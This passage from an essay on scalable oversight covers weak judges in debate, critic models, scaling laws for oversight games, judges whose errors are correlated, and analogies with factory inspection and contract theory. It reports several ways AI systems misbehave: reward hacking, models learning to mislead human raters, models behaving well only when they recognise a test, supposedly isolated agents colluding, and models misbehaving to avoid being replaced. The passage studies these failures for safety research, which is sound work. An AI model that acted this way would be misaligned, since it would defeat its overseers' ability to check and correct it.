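Debate seems less useful when the judge has the same information as the debaters but is less capable. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* that debate beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. Results were mixed on problems such as mathematics, where the judge had the same information. A weak judge may not be able to follow the decisive objection even after hearing it.

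Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, combined debate with weak labels. They trained a weak model on its task with debates between strong models as extra context, then used its labels to train a strong model. They also used several weak models instead of one, because a single judge handled long arguments poorly. The combination did better on the same language tasks that Burns and colleagues had used. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) has since extended the idea to rewarding a stronger model.

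A critic model can help human reviewers without a second model arguing against it. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI had people insert faults into programs and describe them, and trained a model to write criticisms of the code. The planted faults were used both to train the critic and to test it. On mistakes that another model had made naturally, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63 per cent of the time. The critic also reported faults that did not exist. People working with it found about as many real faults as it found alone and reported fewer false ones, so the weaker human reviewers were still useful for filtering out its errors.

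### How large can the gap be?

These experiments mostly test one or two pairs of models. In 2025 researchers studied how an overseer's chances of success change with the gap in ability by having 15 language models play four games against one another. In one game the overseer judged a debate. In another it had to spot a fault that its opponent had hidden in code. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and a simulation in which one player tries to stop an AI from breaking out of a company.

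The researchers rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess players use. The chance that the overseer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(*d* ÷ 400)),

where *d* is the opponent's rating in that game minus the overseer's. If they are equal, the overseer wins half the time. If the opponent is 400 points ahead, the overseer wins one time in 11.

The outcome depends on how quickly each side's rating in the game rises as models become more capable in general. In the debate game, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at deceiving them. That is very good for oversight, because a judge loses little by facing a stronger debater. In the game where models hid faults in code, overseers were ahead overall, since it is hard to write a fault that gets past tests one can't see. But the models hiding faults gained more from extra ability than the overseers did. If that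 continued, they would eventually overtake the overseers.

Oversight of a much stronger model could proceed in steps, as in the chess experiment. A trusted model oversees one slightly stronger than itself, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps are easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose both sides' ratings rise equally fast with capability, the overseer has a built-in advantage worth 400 points, and the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer. In a single step, the overseer is 400 points behind and succeeds 9 per cent of the time. With two steps of 400 points, each is an even contest, and the chance of winning both is 25 per cent. Four steps raise the chance to 33 per cent, but eight lower it to 27 per cent because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of easier steps.

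So even the best plan in this example fails two times out of three, and that figure holds only if a model that has passed inspection can be trusted to inspect the next. In three of the four games, the best number of steps rose with the gap. The researchers also calculated that overseers would have almost no chance at a gap of around 1,000 points. But their 15 models ranged only from 1,103 to 1,377 points in general ability, so this estimate depends on the trends continuing far beyond the range they observed. The games were also fairly simple, with rules that everyone knew.

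### Judges with the same blind spots

A second weak overseer may miss most of the errors that the first one missed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 accepted 1,326 translations, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected only 17 of those. A human expert checked 70 of the 1,309 translations that both judges had accepted and found 3 unfaithful. If the same share held for all 1,309, about 56 bad translations got past both judges, more than three times as many as the second judge could have caught.

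Competing companies made these two judges, yet the models agreed almost completely about what to accept. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that this is a general pattern. They measured how often different models make the same mistakes, adjusting for agreement expected by chance. As models became more capable, their mistakes became more alike. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own.

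Sharing a model's mistakes makes a weak overseer's job harder, whatever its ability, because a mistake it would have made itself looks like a correct answer. Goel and colleagues found that strong models learned more from weak teachers when the two had different knowledge. A somewhat worse overseer that makes different mistakes from the model it checks may therefore be more useful than a better one that resembles the model.

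In *M2F* (2026), a project to turn whole textbooks into Lean, AI reviewers could flag suspicious statements, but only a human expert could approve one, because the AI reviewers might share the translator's mistakes. The expert found nothing to correct. This was reassuring about the translations, but the most expensive part of the process had changed nothing, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to drop it.

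Models can also fail together because they communicate. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another during a test had exchanged messages and worked together. Judges or debaters that can do this are of little use as checks on each other.

### Judges that the training learns to persuade

The weak teachers in Burns and colleagues' experiments gave their labels only once, but a chatbot's developers usually reward the model repeatedly for answers that people seem to like. Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people judging. They trained models in the standard way and then gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether each answer was correct. Some answers were about a long passage of text and others were computer programs.

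Training made the models more convincing but no more accurate, so a company that looked only at approval figures would have seen an improvement. People accepted the trained models' wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a text and 18 for programs. The trained models also wrote programs that were harder to read, and their wrong programs more often passed the simple tests that people wrote.

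The judges' main weakness was lack of time. With a whole afternoon for each program, they would presumably have caught many more of the faults. But nobody had told the models to mislead anyone, and the judges had no reason to suspect that the answers had become less trustworthy. Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the problem from the models' internal activity, but their method, which had worked on models deliberately trained to hide faults, did not work on these models.

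## How far is an AI like a skilled worker under inspection?

Organizations supervised experts they could not fully check long before AI existed. *Supervising unreliable experts*, by yondonfu, attributes part of the world economy's success to how well they learned to do this. If that is right, the people who oversee AI systems can learn from factories and mines.

The argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that overseers of AI fall short of the systems they check in roughly the ways that inspectors fell short of skilled workers. The second is that AI systems have reasons similar to those workers' for turning in work that merely passes inspection. The third is that remedies such as gauges, planted defects and independent inspectors would affect an AI system much as they affected a gunsmith or a steel mill. Even if all three hold, the history is useful only if the historical record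 is accurate about which remedies worked.

### Calling in another craftsman

An inspector who could not judge a musket lock could ask a gunsmith from another town, though it might be hard to find one with no stake in the answer. Perhaps nobody has the skill to judge some of the work that AI systems now do. Even the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz needed a model's help to follow the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture.

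Inspectors also had time to catch up. Springfield took 34 years to reach interchangeable lock parts, and its armourers presumably did not get much better at hiding bad locks in that time. AI developers can replace a model with a far more capable one within a year. In the examples in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), the study of four oversight games, a chain of overseers succeeded less than 52 per cent of the time against a system rated 400 points above the first overseer, and less often against stronger systems.

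The supply of qualified checkers may also shrink. The Colorado mine foreman had usually started as a miner. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that if AI takes over the routine work on which beginners learn a trade, fewer people will become skilled enough to check it. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time and experience limit how cheaply anyone can check the result. Companies can therefore automate more and more work that they can't afford to check. This conclusion assumes that checking will keep requiring human time, which is a poor assumption for mathematical proofs, since Lean can check them by computer, but a better one for business plans.

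### Is checking easier than doing?

Much of the optimism about weak overseers rests on the idea that work is easier to check than to produce. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike gives the example of a model that has written a large program. A person would struggle to find every bug in it, but if another model points to a possible bug, she can tell much more easily whether it is real. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the difference to search, because a producer has to look through many possibilities while a checker looks at one. A thief who tries the 10,000 combinations of a bicycle lock in order needs about 5,000 attempts on average, but only one to check a combination someone else suggests.

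Computer scientists have a precise version of this idea. NP is the class of problems whose solutions come with a proof that is quick to check. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these problems cannot be solved quickly. But NP includes only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so this does not show that most of the problems people care about have easily checked solutions.

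Other problems are harder to check than to solve. Anyone can write a program that is certain to stop, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Optimists answer that an overseer doesn't have to judge every program, because if she can't tell whether one will stop, she can send it back and ask for a simpler one or a proof.

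Sending work back helps only when the inspector finds it doubtful, and a producer that wants to get a fault past her will choose one that looks fine to her. The producer needs only one hiding place, so she has to search them all. The optimists would give her a second AI to look for the fault, so that she only has to judge a specific accusation. Such accusations are often easy to settle, since someone who claims that a program has a security hole can demonstrate it by breaking in. In contests where programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, the tricks have often been easy to recognize once somebody pointed them out. Pessimists reply that if a trick were impossible to recognize, nobody would know about it.

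The two sides could make some progress by looking for faults that take a trained person an hour to confirm after someone points them out, then ten hours, then a hundred. This would not settle whether an overseer can know that no faults are left, which is harder than confirming one.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, thinks the problem starts earlier, with knowing what to check. The title refers to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who, as Wentworth understands him, thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth expects that researching almost any object at home, from a water bottle to a refrigerator, would show that it is worse than it needs to be in ways the buyer never thought to check. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects people who delegate AI safety research to AI to get research with the same kind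 of unnoticed flaws.

One reply to Wentworth is that a buyer has limited time and is still better off with an imperfect refrigerator than with none. The same reasoning is a fair defence of delegating a lot of ordinary work to AI. It is weaker where a single hidden fault could be catastrophic, because the overseer then has to worry about the worst piece of work, not the average one.

The answer varies by task. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* compares how long different tasks take to do and to check. A sudoku takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. A new diet takes one sentence to propose and years to test. Preparing an answer key or a thorough set of tests can make checking easier. Gauges did the same for musket parts, although Springfield needed skilled toolmakers to make the gauges.

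*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which is about university mathematics, argues that AI is most useful for the tasks that have no easy check of this kind. On those tasks, the overseer needs as much competence as the producer. The paper adds that people who understand least are also the worst at judging how much they understand, so a student who can recite a definition but not use it may accept a fluent, faulty proof. It counts research-level argument among the tasks without an easy check. Lean has made that partly out of date, but the paper's point still seems right for modelling an unfamiliar problem.

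Language models don't always check better than they produce, either. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reviews an earlier test in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at checking answers to a set of factual questions than at producing them. It also cites work in which models were better at producing things than at judging them. The paper attributes the Qwen-2 result to facts that were very common in the training data and suggests that the other work concerned a different kind of task, so it does not conclude that the advantage at checking is an illusion.

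An inspector rarely had to catch everything, because even a small chance of a penalty could deter workers from skimping. An overseer of AI can rely on deterrence only if the AI system has something to lose.

### Contracts without wages

Jean Tirole's model of the bribed supervisor is part of the economic theory of principals and agents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI. No contract can state what the agent receives in every possible situation, because people can't foresee every situation or prove afterwards which one occurred. The reward that developers give an AI system in training is incomplete for much the same reasons. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, the system learned to circle the targets that gave points without finishing the race.

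People manage with incomplete contracts because courts and customs fill the gaps. Suppose a firm pays a woman for every box she carries across a room, and a vase is in her way. Her contract doesn't mention the vase, but she walks around it because she knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it or lose her job. A robot that earns reward only for boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems also need some way to consult outside norms. Today's language models are much closer to the woman than to that robot, since they have learned from human writing and can explain why one shouldn't break the vase. It is less clear whether they will still act on this knowledge after a lot of training that rewards only measured output.

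The theory also implies that rewarding whatever is easiest to measure can make the work worse. If a school pays a teacher by test scores, she may neglect creative problem-solving, which tests measure poorly, so a fixed salary may lead to better teaching. Likewise, a developer who can measure a program's speed but not its security might get better code by rewarding the AI less for speed.

The economist Robin Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that Christiano's fear of losing control to AI does not fit what economists know about agents who fail their principals. For *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) searched extensively for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and asked several contract theorists. They found only two papers with such models.

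Most of the models also assume that someone can enforce the contract, that the agent works for pay, and that the principal knows every action open to the agent. A model with that last assumption can't show that nasty surprises are unlikely. Daniel Garrett, an economist whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, described a principal who rewards an AI system for reducing carbon dioxide. She doesn't know that one chemical reaction would do this and also kill everyone, so she ends up rewarding the system for causing it.

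Some more recent theory has the same limitation. *Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) lets the principal and agent disagree about how the world works but assumes the principal is right.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) are more hopeful in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They give the example of a gold miner whose employer can't see how hard he works. The miner has a two in three chance of a good result if he works hard and a one in three chance if he shirks. A good result is worth $2,000 to the employer, and a bad one is worth $500. If the employer pays the miner $100 only for a good result, he earns about $33 more on average by working hard. If the effort costs him less than that, he will work hard, and the employer's average profit will rise from $1,000 to about $1,433.

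This works because the miner wants the $100. Rauba and colleagues argue that self-interest is often a better assumption for AI systems than for people, because developers train the systems to maximize a reward. But a model trained with a reward won't necessarily pursue that reward afterwards. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) objects that AI systems don't naturally care about money, and that making them care would create the conflicts of interest that agency law is meant to control. Many AI failures also come from a lack of competence, and a bonus can't improve a system that is already doing its best.

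Even perfectly aligned aims would not remove the need for checks. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) explains that unequal information can lead an agent to do something the principal doesn't want even when both have the same incentives. The Boeing door plug flew without its bolts even though, as far as anyone knows, nobody at the company wanted it to.

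Penalties raise the same problem as wages. An inspector who examines slightly more than 20 per cent of pieces, and notices half of the skimped ones among them, can deter the worker in the earlier example from skimping at all. If he doesn't care about penalties, she removes only the bad pieces she catches, about 10 per cent of them, and the rest reach the buyer.

An AI system has no savings to lose and can't be sent to prison. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing power could take the place of wages, and Rauba and colleagues cite simulations in which models misbehaved to avoid being replaced, so some models may respond to threats. But an overseer who relied on threats would depend on a motive that developers would rather remove.

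### Training against a check

Developers can change an AI directly, which no employer could do to a worker. A worker whose part was rejected lost some money and could decide for himself what to do next. But when a developer trains a model on an overseer's verdicts, the training reinforces whatever passed, including work that passed by mistake.

Suppose a model has two ways of doing a task. The honest way passes the check 80 per cent of the time. The other way exploits a fault in the check and always passes, but at first the model uses it for only 1 per cent of its work. If each round of training increases the use of each method in proportion to how often it passes, the exploit accounts for nearly half of the work after 20 rounds and nearly 99 per cent after 40. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone. A factory that kept only the workers who passed inspection might also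 end up employing mostly cheats, but it would happen more slowly, and some of the dismissed workers would probably complain.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a good check must be accurate, take much less effort than doing the work, and hold up against a producer trained to beat it. According to the paper, only formal checks, such as proof kernels, program execution and the rules of games, meet all three conditions, while human raters and AI judges fail the last one under enough pressure. This may slightly overrate proof kernels, since people have found bugs in Lean's.

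A mediocre judge is still useful for choosing among finished answers. In the paper's simulation, a judge picks the best-looking of 4,096 answers. A perfect judge would pick one about 3.6 standard deviations better than average, and a judge whose scores correlated at 0.5 with true quality achieved half that improvement. Continued training can do harm, however. The paper cites work by Gao and colleagues in which a model trained against a fixed artificial judge earned ever higher scores, while the true quality of its answers peaked and then fell.

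### Advantages no factory had

Overseers of AI have some tools that Taylor lacked. They can run a model on the same task a hundred times, with no memory of its earlier attempts, and count how often it gets the task wrong. They can also change one detail, such as whether the instructions mention that somebody will check the work, and see whether the results change. Such comparisons are harder with people; economists needed 473 factories and two years to compare auditors under two systems in Gujarat.

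Testing a model with planted defects also takes little effort. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the overseer can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails fewer than one such test in 1,000. A foreman who planted ten defects a day would need 300 working days to learn as much about one inspector.

Ansh describes a harsher test, in which one team designs an oversight method and another has copies of a model try to defeat it. The Navy could not run such a test, because it could not copy the superintendent at Homestead and ask the copy to cheat. A method that survives this attack has been tested more severely than any arrangement in the factories, though Ansh thinks the test may be unfairly hard on some methods.

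Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* also lists realistic planted tests and quick retraining among the ways AI systems differ from employees, but warns that if a model is deceptive, all its copies may be too.

These tests are informative only if the model treats them like real work. Taylor's inspectors could not tell a planted lot from an ordinary one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that leading models very rarely wrote that they might be in a test, but a model can notice a test without writing that it has. The paper cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed awareness of being tested in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases, the model became more likely to misbehave when researchers planted a temptation.

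Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of real tasks, but recognizes nine tests out of ten and behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in only 0.1 per cent of tests. Running more tests won't correct this wrong figure, but will make the overseer more confident in it.

### When the checker is a copy

If one worker in 100 is dishonest, a colleague chosen at random to check the work will be honest about 99 times in 100. But when a copy of a model checks that model's work, the copy may well have the same fault. This arrangement is already common. In a survey reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026), 47 per cent of 377 engineers and engineering leaders said their organizations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

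Using a different model helps less than one might hope. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas the figure for typical human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Averaging the forecasts of three equally good forecasters reduces the typical error by about a third if their errors have a correlation of 0.2, but by only 8 per cent if the correlation is 0.77. If the trend that Goel and colleagues found continues, models' errors will become more correlated as the models improve.

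*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports somewhat more encouraging results for 15 models that anyone can download. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. Reading the models' judgements from their internal activity instead of their written answers reduced the share of false claims on which two models wrongly agreed from 13.3 to 9.1 per cent. This happened because the individual judgements became more accurate, and the remaining errors were at least as correlated as before.

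### More work than anyone can review

The mine foreman had about five minutes for each miner. Reviewers of AI-written code are running short of time too. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that the average change to Meta's code grew by 106 per cent in a year, while changes per developer rose by 51 per cent. If both figures cover the same changes, each developer was producing about three times as many lines. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

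Giving the reviewers AI tools may not be enough. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI for reviewing had no less difficulty keeping up. The people with the longest queues may have been the most likely to try the tools, so this doesn't prove that the tools are useless. The developers found it more useful when the company gave reviewing more time and support, when authors checked more of their code before submitting it, and when reviewers focused on what mattered most.

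A factory faced the same choice when output rose, but an extra worker could also help inspect the work. A company that adds a thousand copies of a model adds no people who can check them.

### How far can the historical record be trusted?

Official inquiries tend to make inspection look worse than it was. The Truman committee went to Lockland because inspectors there had complained, and no one collected anything like Lockland's 1,300 pages of testimony at engine plants where inspection was working well. We therefore can't tell from the committee's records how typical Lockland was.

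Defects that never came to light have the opposite effect, and the deceptions that people discovered are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose producers tried 100 deceptions, 60 clumsy and 40 subtle, and people discovered half of the clumsy ones but only one in 20 of the subtle ones. The archives would then contain 30 clumsy deceptions and 2 subtle ones, and a historian might conclude that cheats were nearly always clumsy. A very capable AI system that deceived its overseers would presumably do it subtly, and historical records contain the least evidence about subtle deception.

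Firms and governments probably also delegated work more readily when they knew how to check it. If so, the historical record comes mostly from tasks that suited inspection, but people are already giving AI systems many tasks that are hard to check.

Accounts of successful inspection can also mislead. Taylor was promoting his own system, and several of the MPs who praised checkweighers had been checkweighers themselves. Places with different kinds of inspection usually differed in other ways too, as NUMMI did from the old Fremont plant, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of inspection. The experiment in Gujarat avoided this problem, but it concerned smoke, which a second technician could measure again. An overseer of AI often has no second measurement to check against.

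A single case is better evidence that something can happen than of how often it happens. Any producer that knows which items the inspector will test could do what Homestead did with its sample plates, and a model that recognizes its tests is in a similar position. The tapping on the wing line is harder to apply to AI, because the inspectors tolerated it partly to stay on good terms with men they worked beside every day.
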